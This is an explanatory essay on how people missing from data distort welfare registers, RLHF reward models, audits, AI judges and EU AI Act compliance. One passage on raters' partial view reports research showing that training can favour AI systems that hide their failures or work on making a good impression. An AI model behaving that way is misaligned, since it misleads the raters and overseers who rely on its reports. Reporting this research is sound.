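A second source is most useful when it reaches people in a different way from the first. The welfare office could compare its register with tax records, but both would tend to leave out people who work informally and move often, so the two could agree closely and both be wrong. School enrolment or vaccination records would be better, because families can appear in them without a payslip or a permanent address.

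Reading a dataset's inclusion rules takes almost no effort and can reveal an omission before anyone collects data. If a register requires a permanent address, officials already know that families without one are absent, but they still need a count to learn how many there are.

Visiting households at random can show whether a dataset has missed people and roughly how many. In the district, 60 of the 1,000 households (6%) are poor and unregistered. Interviewers who visit 50 households chosen at random, costing $200 at $4 a visit, have about a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 60. Estimating the share of poor households that are unregistered takes more visits. With 250 visits, costing $1,000, the interviewers would meet about 50 poor households and could estimate that share to within about 11 percentage points.

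If the interviewers choose households from the register, they will never meet an unregistered one. They could instead pick buildings from satellite images or walk randomly chosen streets. Even then, they would miss families living in vehicles or moving between relatives unless they also looked in car parks and asked each household who had slept there the night before.

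## What a reward model learns about people nobody asked

Chatbot developers cannot write a formula for a good answer, so they ask people to compare answers, then train a reward model to predict their choices. The raters are the sampling frame, because a preference enters the data only if someone who holds it compares two answers.

The usual method is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, describe its three steps:

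1. Developers train a language model on good examples of the task.
2. The model writes pairs of answers to many prompts, people choose the better answer in each pair, and developers train a reward model to predict those choices.
3. Developers adjust the language model so that its answers get higher scores from the reward model, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model of step 1.

The reward model gives each answer a score r. The *Bradley–Terry formula*, which dates from 1952, turns two scores into a prediction:

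chance that a rater picks X over Y = e^r(X) / (e^r(X) + e^r(Y)).

The predicted chance that a rater picks X depends only on the gap between the scores. A gap of 0 means an even chance, a gap of 1 means 73% and a gap of 2 means 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible, so if a share p of raters picks X, the best-fitting gap is ln(p / (1 − p)).

### A minority inside the average and outside it

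Suppose 95% of a chatbot's users pick answer X over answer Y with probability 0.8, and the other 5% pick X with probability 0.1. If everyone rates the pair, X wins 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 76.5% of the comparisons.

| Who rates | Share of comparisons X wins | Learned gap |
|---|---|---|
| The 95% and the 5% | 76.5% | 1.18 |
| A uniform population that picks X 76.5% of the time | 76.5% | 1.18 |
| The 95% only | 80% | 1.39 |

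The reward model learns the same gap from the first two populations, even though one of them contains a minority that strongly prefers Y. When that minority is missing from the data, the gap rises to 1.39. The change can't be detected from the data, because 80% is an ordinary result and the formula fits it exactly.

Asking the minority for ratings helps them surprisingly little. In step 3, the odds that the finished chatbot writes X are its original odds multiplied by e^(gap/β), where β is the strength of the penalty for drifting. If the chatbot originally wrote X and Y equally often and β is 0.5, the finished chatbot writes X 94% of the time without the minority's ratings and 91% with them. The minority would have to make up 43% of raters for Y to get the higher score.

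Chakraborty and colleagues prove that a single reward model must differ from a group's preferences by a minimum amount, which grows as the group's share of raters shrinks and its preferences become more distinctive. They also trained reward models on data from two groups with opposed preferences. The reward model correctly predicted 70% of one group's choices when both groups had the same number of raters, but only 42%, below the 50% expected from guessing, when the other group was ten times as large.

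Comparisons also leave out how much an answer matters to someone. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives the example of a chatbot that advises American students on applying to college. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a federal grant for poorer students, so training teaches the chatbot to mention it less. Suppose reading about the grant takes one point from each of the richer 80% and gives fifty points to each of the poorer 20%. Users then gain 9.2 points on average when the chatbot mentions the grant, but answers that mention it lose four comparisons out of five.

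Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a reward model of this kind ranks answers by their *Borda count*, the average share of comparisons each answer wins. They also prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. So including poorer students among the raters is necessary but may not be enough.

### Missing from the ratings or from the prompts

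Each record in a preference dataset contains a prompt, two answers and a choice. People can be missing because they never rate anything, like the 5% in the example, or because no prompt concerns them, even though the chatbot's answers will affect them. When a landlord asks a chatbot to draft a letter threatening eviction, the tenant neither writes the request nor compares the drafts.

These absences need different remedies. Hiring tenants as raters won't help much if all the prompts are about recipes and homework. If only landlords compare the drafts, adding prompts about evictions won't help much either. If no prompt resembles the landlord's request, the reward model has to extrapolate from whatever raters liked on other prompts, such as a firm and confident tone.

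Raters may also see only part of what an answer does. Suppose a threatening letter is worth 1 point to the landlord and a fair one 0.5, but the threatening letter does the tenant 3 points of harm and the fair one does none. A rater who sees only how well each letter serves the landlord compares 1 with 0.5 and, by the Bradley–Terry formula, picks the threatening letter 62% of the time. A rater who also saw the harm to the tenant would compare −2 with 0.5 and pick it 8% of the time. Hiring more raters with the same limited view would make the 62% estimate more precise without moving it toward 8%.

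*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang et al., 2024) proves that when raters see only part of an AI system's behaviour, training can favour systems that hide their failures or spend effort on making a good impression. A user who is also a rater may discover a hidden failure later and rate the next answer lower. The tenant can't rate answers, so the ratings never reflect the tenant's loss.

### What audits of reward models have found

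Auditors cannot tell whose choices a reward model fits unless they know who made each choice. *From Efficiency to Equity* (Gowaikar, Berard and colleagues, 2025) points out that several widely used preference datasets, including Safe RLHF, WebGPT and Helpful and Harmless, do not record which rater gave which answer. Auditors therefore cannot calculate a reward model's error for each rater in those datasets and have to test the model on other people.

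Li, Fang and colleagues (2025) ran the broadest such audit in *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally*. They used PRISM, a dataset in which more than 1,500 people from around the world scored language models' answers and described themselves in a survey. For each of nine reward models, they measured how often the model ranked a pair of answers the same way as the participant who had scored them. They then compared these agreement rates between groups defined by nine attributes.

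| Attribute | Gap between the best- and worst-matched groups, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Religion | 7.8 to 16.1 |
| Location | 2.7 to 8.1 |
| Ethnicity | 3.5 to 8.4 |
| Gender | 0.8 to 5.6 |

The ranges cover the nine reward models. Differences by religion were too large to attribute to chance in eight of the models, and differences by gender in four. The sizes of the gaps are hard to compare across attributes because there were ten religious groups and only three genders, and the widest gap among many small groups tends to be larger even when a model treats them all alike. The largest model Li and colleagues tested had the widest gap by religion, although they suggest that larger models tend to be fairer.

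PRISM may overrepresent people who speak English and use the internet. An audit based on it can show that a reward model fits Hindu participants worse than Christian ones, but it can't measure the model's agreement with people who are offline, because the dataset doesn't include them.

Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, compared seven open reward models with American opinion surveys covering 493 questions and 60 demographic groups. Elle had each reward model score every possible answer to a question, converted the scores into percentages, and measured how close these were to each group's real answers. How well a model matched people overall depended mostly on the model. The order of the groups, from best matched to worst, was much more stable, with an average rank correlation of 0.67 between models. (A correlation of 1 would mean that every model put the groups in the same order.)

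*Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All* (2025) found a similar pattern in eight leading reward models. The differences between groups in the largest model correlated above 0.8 with those in all but two of the others. The study suggests that similar training data and methods may be the cause. If so, switching to another reward model may do little for a group that the current one serves badly.

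A group's way of writing can be scarce in the data too. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) tested 17 reward models on African American Language (AAL), a variety of English spoken by many Black people in the United States and Canada. The researchers converted a standard set of prompts and answers into AAL, using rules checked by AAL speakers, and counted how often each model still scored the better answer higher. Accuracy fell in all 17 models, by 4 percentage points on average, and significantly so in 12. When a user asked for a partner's phone PIN in mainstream English, one model scored a refusal higher than an answer that gave a PIN, but it reversed that ranking when the same exchange was in AAL.

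The researchers also found that AAL was rare in the datasets used to train reward models, which they think may partly explain the drop. The evidence that reward models generally give AAL lower scores is weaker. All 17 models scored mainstream English higher when a program had converted one version into the other. When people had written both versions, six models favoured mainstream English, nine favoured AAL and two showed no clear difference. The human-written texts were mostly social media posts without prompts, which made them unusual input for reward models but more natural examples of AAL.

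Most of these audits cover models from 2024 or earlier. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) tested a more recent reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, by keeping each answer the same and changing only a demographic detail in the prompt. The model gave systematically higher scores when the prompt indicated that a person was white or male.

### Training for the worst-off group

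Chakraborty and colleagues propose replacing the single average with a separate reward model for each group. Their method, MaxMin-RLHF, works as follows:

1. Developers decide how many groups to look for and start with one reward model for each.
2. An algorithm assigns each rater to the reward model that best predicts that rater's choices.
3. Each reward model trains on the choices of the raters assigned to it. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the assignments settle.
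4. In each round of training the chatbot, the algorithm finds the group whose average reward is lowest and adjusts the chatbot to raise it.

The chatbot that results should maximise

the lowest, among all groups, of (average reward for the group) − (penalty for drifting).

In the example with X and Y, the majority's reward model learns a gap of 1.39 in favour of X, and the minority's learns a gap of 2.20 in favour of Y. If each group's two scores average zero, X scores 0.69 for the majority and −1.10 for the minority, while Y scores −0.69 and 1.10. If we ignore the penalty, the chatbot should write each answer half the time, which gives both groups an average score of 0. Any other mix would leave one group below 0. The minority's size no longer matters, provided its reward model is accurate.

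This result depends on where each group's scale starts, and comparisons do not reveal that. If Y is instead worth zero to both groups, the minority is the worse-off group whenever the chatbot writes X at all, so the chatbot should write only Y. In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2026) acknowledge that comparisons do not determine each group's scale, and they add an assumption that makes the scales comparable.

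MaxMin-RLHF also needs enough raters from the minority. In one of Chakraborty and colleagues' experiments with film reviews, the majority wanted positive reviews and the minority, which supplied 20% of the preferences, wanted short ones. MaxMin-RLHF satisfied both groups. Mukherjee and colleagues repeated this with smaller minorities and found that the minority did about as well as the majority only once its share reached roughly 20%. With fewer raters, the minority's reward model became unreliable, so the chatbot was trained on a poor estimate of what the minority wanted.

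Their alternative, SharedRep-RLHF, assumes that groups care about many of the same qualities but weight them differently:

reward for a group = w₁ × quality 1 + w₂ × quality 2 + …

The reward model learns to recognise the qualities from everyone's comparisons and learns only the weights w separately for each group, so it has less to learn from a small group's data alone. The table shows the minority's average score for chatbots trained with each method, on film reviews and school maths problems. A chatbot trained on the groups' true preferences scored 0.81 on the reviews and 0.41 on the maths.

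| Minority's share of the data | Reviews, MaxMin | Reviews, SharedRep | Maths, MaxMin | Maths, SharedRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 5% | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 10% | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| 15% | not reported | not reported | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

SharedRep-RLHF did better for every small minority, but MaxMin-RLHF did better on maths once the minority reached 15%. The 20% figure therefore comes from one task and isn't a general threshold. The researchers invented the groups' preferences and told the algorithm who belonged to which group. Real groups may have less in common, and developers may not know who belongs to them.

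Neither method can help a group with no raters. MaxMin-RLHF protects the worst-off group it has found, so if the 5% never rate, it finds only the majority, and the chatbot writes X as often as the penalty allows. SharedRep-RLHF could recognise every quality the missing people care about, but it would still have no data to learn their weights from. Mukherjee and colleagues give a bound on the error in a group's rewards that shrinks as the whole dataset grows and does not depend on the group's own size. That bound cannot hold for a group of size zero, because any weights for that group would fit the data equally well.

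Other repairs also require information about groups. Li and colleagues propose FaRM, which retrains a reward model to give similar scores to answers that represent different groups' views. It needs pairs of answers labelled by group. In one model, FaRM cut the average gap in agreement from 5.5 to 3.1 percentage points, but the model's score on a test of difficult conversations fell from 84.9 to 73.9. The method in *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (2026) relies on group attributes, which developers can take from the prompt or infer about the user.

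### Why several reward models can agree and be wrong

Developers sometimes train several reward models, called an *ensemble*, and treat disagreement among them as a warning. Random differences in training alone can cause disagreement, even when nobody is missing from the data. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) reports an experiment in which ten reward models started from the same language model and trained on the same data, yet gave substantially different scores to the same answers.

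It can also be absent when somebody is. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, split each model's error into a part that all the models share and a part of its own. If J models have independent errors of their own, then

variance of the average score's error = shared variance + own variance / J

expected disagreement = own variance × (J − 1) / J.

The shared error appears only in the first formula. Adding models reduces the damage from their individual errors but not from an error they all make, and disagreement among them doesn't reveal that error. Afrin and Shihab prove that nobody can identify the shared error from the models' scores without outside information or further assumptions, much as nobody can tell from two lists of names how many people are missing from both.

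A missing group creates this kind of error. Suppose ten reward models each learn from 1,000 comparisons made by the 95%. Their estimates of the reward gap between X and Y will typically fall within about 0.08 of 1.39. With 100,000 comparisons each, the estimates will fall within about 0.008. The missing 5% have a gap of −2.20, so the extra data makes the estimates agree more closely without bringing them any closer to what those people want.

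Afrin and Shihab report that, in earlier experiments, ensembles of reward models worked better when their members differed before reward training began, although all the members still shared some failures. If every member learns from the same raters, these differences cannot reveal the preferences of people who gave no ratings.

Some shared errors can be detected without knowing the right answer. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) pairs each factual claim with its opposite. If two models accept both, they must share at least one error. In most pairs of models, the minimum shared error was above zero. But the test works only when models contradict themselves. Reward models that consistently score X above Y do not contradict themselves, and neither do the raters they learned from, so the test can't detect an error they share.

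### Uncertainty estimates and unusual inputs

A single reward model can also provide an estimate of its uncertainty. The methods compared in *RewardUQ* (2026) put an upper and a lower bound around each score to reflect the limits of a finite dataset. More comparisons of the same kind narrow the bounds. In the example, the bounds would converge on 1.39, the correct figure for the people who rated.

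These uncertainty estimates are only moderately reliable even for their intended purpose. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) found that existing methods generally helped identify trustworthy predictions, but their performance varied between datasets. The study's own method did best. Even a method that was better at recognising uncertain scores would not reveal when a confident score fails to account for people missing from the data.

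Other methods detect unusual inputs. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (2025) measures how far a prompt and its answers are from the training data, and sends the most distant cases to a stronger AI model to judge. It keeps this distance separate from ordinary disagreement among raters. This could help when someone unlike the people in the training data uses the chatbot, for example by writing in a dialect that is rare in that data.

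The alarm does not help if the missing people never write. It may not help even if they do, because an unfamiliar person can send a familiar input. A low-income student might ask "How do I apply to college?" in the same words as a richer one. The prompt and both answers would look normal, so the alarm would not go off. In the landlord's case, an unusual request might set off the alarm, but the warning would be about the request and contain no information about the tenant.

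Siththaranjan and colleagues look for disagreement among the raters. Their method, *distributional preference learning*, gives each answer a range of possible scores. An answer that half of raters love and half hate will win about half its comparisons, whether the other answer is good or bad, so the method gives it a wide range. They summarise the results with r², the share of the variation in scores that the prompts and answers explain. A low r² suggests that something unrecorded, such as the raters' incomes or aims, is affecting the choices.

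They tested this on a dataset in which some raters had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. In one version of the method, r² was 0.53 for the combined data, 0.89 for the helpfulness choices alone and 0.77 for the harmlessness choices alone, so the method had detected the mixture without labels. Avoiding answers with a low worst-case score also made the reward model safer. The best version favoured the harmful answer on 13% of *jailbreak* prompts (prompts designed to get round a chatbot's safety training), compared with 25% for an ordinary reward model.

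The same figures show that removing people who disagree makes the remaining data look more consistent. Without the harmlessness choices, r² rose from 0.53 to 0.89. But an ordinary reward model trained on the helpfulness choices alone favoured the harmful answer on 52% of the jailbreak prompts, twice as often as one trained on both.

### Simulated raters

If real members of a group are hard to reach, developers can ask a language model to answer as one of them. This is cheap, and researchers already do it. Chakraborty and colleagues, for example, used GPT-4 to simulate the raters in their larger experiments. That was reasonable for testing an algorithm, since the researchers chose the preferences themselves, but the simulated ratings provide no evidence about what any real group prefers.

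A simulated member of a missing group is also a guess based on other data. Li and colleagues had GPT-4o write answers to controversial questions from the viewpoint of various groups and scored the answers with reward models. The non-religious answers averaged −6.33 and the Buddhist ones −7.23. The reward models may be biased against Buddhist views, or GPT-4o may have written a caricature of them. It is unclear which, because no Buddhists checked the answers.

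Naming a group in the prompt does not reliably make a reward model match that group better. Elle tried three ways to do this, including adding a short biography and telling the model to answer as a member of the group. The effects were small, and most reward models matched a group better without the added text.

Using several language models to simulate people does not remove the problem, because their mistakes overlap. *Wrong Together* (2026) found that such models shared errors that varied from country to country. These errors can distort comparisons between countries, whereas an error of the same size everywhere would largely cancel out.

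For estimates of differences, disagreement among the simulators still separated invalid results from valid ones with an AUC of 0.87, where 0.5 is no better than chance. The researchers then imagined sending the most disputed estimates to real people and keeping the rest. This reduced the share of estimates that human data contradicted, but about half of those they kept remained unresolved, however many they sent. Developers could therefore use disagreement to decide what to ask people first, but agreement among the simulators was not a good reason to skip asking.

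Once developers know whom they have missed, asking a few real people from that group can reveal a large difference in preferences. If 20 of the missing 5% compared X and Y, about 2 would pick X, compared with about 16 of 20 people from the majority. A sample that small could not train a reward model, but it would show that the existing one does not represent their preferences. For people like the tenant, developers would also have to write prompts about their situation and show them what each answer would lead to.

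## Whether tests, auditors and AI judges notice a missing group

Developers can ask a missing group what it wants only if somebody has noticed that the group is missing. The usual check on a model, a test set, rarely reveals this. Developers typically set aside part of their data before training, often a tenth, and measure the model's errors on it. If the hypothetical welfare office holds back a tenth of its register, it will again find a recall of about 90%, because none of the 60 unregistered poor households can be in that tenth. Repeating the test with new random splits reduces the effect of chance, but those households are still missing because every split comes from the same register.

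Ceccon and colleagues needed complete datasets to test models on groups missing from the training data, and the welfare office does not have a complete dataset.

### An audit of a child welfare model

An outside auditor can look beyond the test set. In 2019 and 2020 Eticas, the firm that later audited Robot Laura, examined a national system in Latin America that scores 3.9 million children for the risk that someone is violating their rights. Eticas delivered its report in March 2020, but the institutions that commissioned it never published it. Galdon Clavell and Magaard first described the findings in July 2026, without naming the country.

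The model uses 280 variables from seven administrative sources, including the census, school records, criminal records and the child protection agency's files. Each month it produces lists for childhood offices in pilot municipalities, with alerts for children in the top 5% of estimated risk. Its developers chose the label that was easiest to predict, entry into a programme that separates children from their families. The label misses children whose cases never reach the agency, as well as those who stay out of the programme because it has no room or a judge decides against separation.

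About 3 in every 1,000 children enter the programme. The model's reported AUC was 0.94, but at the alert threshold it identified only 73% of the children who entered. At those rates, about 11,700 of all 3.9 million children would enter, and the model would flag 8,500 of them and miss 3,200. It would flag 195,000 children in total, so only about 4% of alerts would be for a child who entered the programme.

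Galdon Clavell and Magaard call the AUC of 0.94 misleading and say that the rarity of the event inflated it. It is doubtful that rarity had this effect, because the AUC compares one child who entered the programme with one who did not, so it does not depend on how many there are of each. The 0.94 is also consistent with the 73%, since a model that finds 73% of cases in the top 5% has an AUC of about 0.95 if both groups' scores follow bell curves. But caseworkers still need to know the 73%, because someone who hears only "94%" may wrongly assume that a child without an alert is safe.

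The auditors also compared groups within the test data. The model rated children with national citizenship as high-risk 1.62 times as often as foreign children. The auditors thought many foreign children were probably missing from the records, because many migrant children have no national identity number, although foreign children might really be safer. Indigenous children received higher scores than other children even though the developers had left indigenous status out of the model. Leaving it out made the difference harder to monitor.

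The developers had also excluded children aged 16 and 17, and children with no information about their parents, from both training and testing. The system still scores these children every month, but none of its performance figures cover them. The audit found that the model rated children aged 14 to 17 as high-risk unusually often, but this result comes from the test data, so it presumably describes only 14- and 15-year-olds.

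| Flaw | What could reveal it |
|---|---|
| The model misses 27% of the children who enter the programme | Calculating the detection rate at the alert threshold |
| Foreign children get fewer high-risk ratings | Comparing groups in the test data |
| Migrant children are probably underrepresented | Asking who lacks an identity number |
| The system scores 16- and 17-year-olds and children without parental data, but nobody tested it on them | Comparing the children who get scores with those in the test data |
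| Children whose cases never reach the agency count as unharmed | Asking how a child gets the label |

Calculations on the test data were enough to find the missed children and the difference by nationality. Finding the other flaws required asking who was excluded and how. Developers could automate one of these checks by listing every kind of person who gets a score but does not appear in the test data. That list would include the 16- and 17-year-olds, but not children who have no record at all.

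### Finding badly served groups without group labels

Many datasets don't record nationality, income or other traits an auditor might want to compare. Researchers have developed methods to protect or find badly served groups without data on who belongs to them.

One is *distributionally robust optimisation*, which trains a model for the worst plausible mix of people instead of the average. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, apply it as follows:

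1. Developers choose α, the smallest share of the data that any group they want to protect might have.
2. The algorithm considers every way of reweighting the records that stays within a distance r = (1/α − 1)² of the original data.
3. It trains the model to minimise the average loss under the worst of those reweightings. In effect, records with high losses count for more, whoever they belong to.

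Hashimoto and colleagues prove that no group with at least the chosen share can have an average loss above this worst case. Suppose the model misses 14 of the welfare office's 140 registered poor households, and the office wants to protect any group that makes up at least half of the 140. Then r is 1, and the worst reweighting raises the miss rate from 10% to 40%. The true rate for such a group can't exceed 20% (14 / 70), so the 40% bound is correct but loose. For groups as small as a fifth, r is 16 and the worst case is 100%, so the bound is uninformative.

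The method can still help a group stay in the data. Hashimoto and colleagues simulated two groups of equal size whose members left a service in proportion to the errors they suffered. Under ordinary training, accuracy was similar for both groups at first, but small chance differences grew, and after 500 rounds almost nobody from one group remained. The robust method prevented this decline in their examples. But it can't bring back a group that has gone, because it reweights existing records and can't create new ones. Hashimoto and colleagues state that no algorithm can control a group's loss once its chance of appearing in the data is close to zero.

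Other methods search the test data for clusters of records on which a model does badly. In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) tried this on a model that detects enlarged hearts in chest X-rays. They set aside 22,281 of the dataset's 223,228 images for testing and clustered them using the model's predictions and image features from a general-purpose AI model. Accuracy ranged from 61% to 92% across the 15 resulting clusters, but only from 80% to 94% across groups defined by recorded facts such as age, race and the angle of the X-ray.

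In the least accurate cluster, the model caught 98% of enlarged hearts but correctly cleared only 2% of the patients without one. This is partly a product of the method, because clustering by the model's predictions tends to group the patients it has flagged. The clusters can also be hard to interpret, a limitation that *Beyond Metadata* (2026) raises about earlier tools such as GEORGE and Domino. Bissoto and colleagues could not explain why the share of cases caught differed by 24 percentage points between two clusters with similar recorded characteristics. A cluster search also needs several records from the same kind of person, with known outcomes. Every image in this study came from someone who had an X-ray, so the search could not find a group of people who never had one.

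A method from June 2026 estimates how a model will perform in a population where nobody has observed any outcomes. Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, use records without outcomes from the new population, together with an older population in which some outcomes are known. In its simplest form, the estimate is

error in the new population = average of μ(x) over the people in it,

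where μ(x) is the model's average error for people with characteristics x whose outcomes are known.

Suppose a hospital tests 810 of its 900 town patients but only 20 of its 100 rural patients. A model is wrong for 10% of the tested town patients and 30% of the tested rural ones, so its error among all tested patients is 10.5%. In a new hospital where 60% of patients are rural, the expected error is 22% (0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 30%). Ulichney and Coston's full method also corrects for mistakes in estimating these quantities. On real hospital records, its estimates were closer to the true error than those of methods that corrected for only the missing outcomes or only the change in population.

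The estimate depends on four assumptions:

- In the old population, among people with the same recorded characteristics, those with known outcomes are like those without.
- People with the same recorded characteristics face the same risks in both populations.
- Every kind of person in the old population had some chance of having their outcome observed.
- The new population contains no kind of person whom the old one lacked or almost lacked.

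The data cannot be used to directly test either of the first two assumptions. If the new hospital also treats nomadic herders and the old one never did, the last assumption fails and μ(x) has no value for them. An evaluator could notice this problem because the herders would appear in the new hospital's records, but would miss it if the herders never visited that hospital either.

### Asking a language model who is missing

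Language models have an advantage over all these methods because they have learned from general text, which discusses homeless people, nomads and undocumented workers whether or not a particular dataset includes them. The welfare office could give a model the register's entry rules and ask who could not register. If the rules require a permanent address, a capable model should name homeless people. Its answer adds information from outside the register, which a reward model's uncertainty estimate does not. Asking costs almost nothing and could suggest groups officials have never considered.

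In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) provide some support for this idea. They showed models 15 words and asked for every word that met a stated rule, such as containing a double letter. They scored the answers by F1, which penalises both omissions and wrong inclusions and has a maximum of 1. GPT-5.1 scored 0.67 when it answered immediately and 0.98 when it could reason first. Checking a list of groups against a register's entry rules is a similar task, provided someone has the list and the rules describe what really keeps people out.

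Language models have been less reliable at noticing omissions than additions. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) deleted about a tenth of the lines from poems, number sequences and proposed software changes, then gave 14 models the original and shortened versions and asked which lines were missing. The best model averaged an F1 of 71%, and none scored above 40% on the software changes. When the researchers inserted lines instead, the three models they tested scored at least 86%. Visibly marking each gap raised scores by an average of 35.7%. Fu and colleagues suggest that the models' attention mechanism struggles with gaps because a gap contains no text to attend to.

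Newer models have largely solved parts of this benchmark. *Croissant Tasks* (2026) reports that in a re-run, Claude 4 Sonnet scored about 99% on poems and 100% on number sequences. On software changes it scored 23% or 45%, depending on which of two reconstructions of the test the researchers used. The leading models of late 2026 are newer still, so the 2025 scores are a poor guide to how well AI can now compare two texts. The benchmark is also easier than finding a missing group, because the models had the complete original. If the welfare office had a complete list of households, ordinary software could find the 60 missing ones.

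*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) is closer to the office's problem, since its AI judges had to work out what a document should have contained. The judges received the transcript of a medical consultation and a written note about it. The researchers had removed a fact, such as an allergy, from some notes and added or altered a fact in others. They measured how often a judge scored the faulty note below a correct version, counting ties as half, so guessing would give 50%. Eight judge designs scored 79–94% on added or altered facts but only 50–63% on omissions.

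Telling the judge to look for omissions, combining eight answers and having software rewrite the prompt did not make detection usable. Having the model first list the facts in the transcript and then check the note for each one helped more. One version caught 25% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 3% of complete notes. Another caught 37% and wrongly flagged 6%. The eight original designs all used one family of models with reasoning turned off. Judges from a second family did somewhat better on single notes but were still much worse at detecting omissions than additions.

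The office could likewise list the groups known to live in the district and check how many people from each are on the register, instead of asking a model "Is anyone missing?" Fox and colleagues' judges could take their list of facts from the transcript, but the office would have to compile its list from a census, charities or residents, and would leave out any group missing from all of these sources.

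### Naming a group and showing that it was left out

A model can name a missing group by luck if it names enough groups. Chen and colleagues gave models lists of words with a particular meaning, after adding two wrong words to some lists and removing two right words from others. Two smaller models caught 71% and 86% of the added words but only 10% and 15% of the removed ones. A larger model recovered 38% of the removed words but also suggested more than five unsupported additions for each complete list.

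In a similar test, GPT-5.1 was given a clear rule and all 15 candidate words. It recovered 64% of the removed words but also suggested additions to 54% of the complete lists, so its suggestions were weak evidence that anything was missing.

Chen and colleagues also explain why no reviewer, human or machine, can certify that a list is complete by checking only the candidates it thinks of. Two populations could match on every candidate checked and still differ elsewhere. A trustworthy total would show whether the list is too short, but not who is missing. Without a total, reviewers can notice a particular omission but can't establish that there are no others.

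AI reviewers also report gaps that do not exist. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed AI reviews of papers from Nature-family journals. The study describes 37 cases where the AI said that information was missing although the reviewed paper contained it, and attributes this to models losing details when they summarise long material.

Suppose a model reads the district's entry rules and suggests that the register may be missing homeless families, nomadic herders and elderly people living alone. All three suggestions are plausible, but visits might show that homeless families are missing, that no herders live in the district and that nearly all the elderly people are registered. Even a missing group may not have lost much, as with the households without phones in Cox's Bazar.

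| Claim | Evidence needed | Can a model supply it from general knowledge? |
|---|---|---|
| The group might be missing | Entry rules and knowledge of who lives in such places | Often |
| The group is missing | A comparison of the register with an outside count | No |
| The omission harmed the group | Its members' needs, and what they would otherwise have received | No |

Even when auditors know that a group is missing, they may be unable to test the model on it, as with the households without phone records in the Novissi fairness audit.

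### Appeals, field visits and residents

Appeals reveal errors without anyone having to search for them, but they come mostly from people who know that a decision was made about them. Suppose appeals come from 4 of the 14 poor households that the district's model misjudged and 3 of the 60 that were unregistered. Four of the seven appeals then concern the model, although it caused only 14 of the 74 exclusions. If the appeal form requires a registration number, even those three unregistered households can't appeal.

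Appeals are a poor way to count the people missing from the data, but they can show why people were left out. If one family complained that it could not register without an address, the office would have reason to look for others in the same position.

Courts can order access to a system that its operators would prefer to keep closed. Galdon Clavell and Magaard describe court-ordered examinations of a facial recognition system in Buenos Aires in 2022. The law restricted the system to searches for people on a fugitive list, but the examiners found that operators had used it to search for more than 15,000 people who were not on the list. Without a court order, auditors may be unable to examine a system. Amnesty International tried to audit a system that matches official records in the Indian state of Telangana, but could not finish because it was denied access. The people in the Buenos Aires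 case had been entered in the system. Access to a system's files does not reveal people who were never entered in it.

Field visits can produce a test set without the register's gaps. If the office makes 250 random visits to estimate the register's gap, about 15 of the 50 poor households it meets should be unregistered. Counting those 15 as missed, the office would measure a recall of about 63%, give or take 13 percentage points. Even the top of that range is well below the reported 90%. The visits would also show what the unregistered households have in common, while appeals and AI suggestions can provide only clues. Visits take longer than asking a model and can still miss people without a fixed home.

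Residents on an audit team may know about obstacles that appear in no official rule, such as a registration office that opens only during working hours. Galdon Clavell and Magaard argue that auditors should treat communities as a source of ground truth and estimate missing populations independently of official records. The neighbourhood meetings in Bangladesh partly support this, because residents could rank almost every household, though not accurately. But interviewers had already listed those households, so the result does not show that residents would have added any the interviewers missed. Residents may also overlook or shun newcomers, so the team should include people from the groups that seem most likely to be missing.

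These checks can build on one another. A language model can suggest groups in minutes, residents can rule out those that do not live in the area, and interviewers can search for the rest. The office should also visit some places at random to look for groups that nobody suggested.

Most systems get no outside check. Galdon Clavell and Magaard count fewer than 20 published independent audits and assessments of deployed systems across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, and South and Southeast Asia over the past decade. Eticas does such audits and so has an interest in arguing for more of them, but its own unpublished child welfare report shows how easily findings can stay hidden.

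### What the EU AI Act requires

*Article 10* of the European Union's AI Act requires the training, validation and testing data for systems the Act classes as high-risk to be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the system's intended purpose. Where applicable, the data must also have appropriate statistical properties for the people or groups on whom the provider intends the system to be used. The summary on the European Commission's *Article 10* page leaves out "sufficiently" and "as far as possible", which makes it stricter than the law.

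Because the rule covers testing data, a provider can't comply by training on better data and then testing on the old register. The article allows a combination of datasets to meet the standard, so a provider could add a field survey to an incomplete register. It requires providers to look for biases that could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. According to Springlex's *Article 10 Data and data governance*, they must also identify data gaps that prevent compliance and work out how to address them.

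These requirements do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products, according to the leasing industry federation Leaseurope. The law firm Cooley reports that the amending law came into force on 27 July 2026. One aim was to give companies time to obtain the technical standards and guidelines they need to comply, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*.

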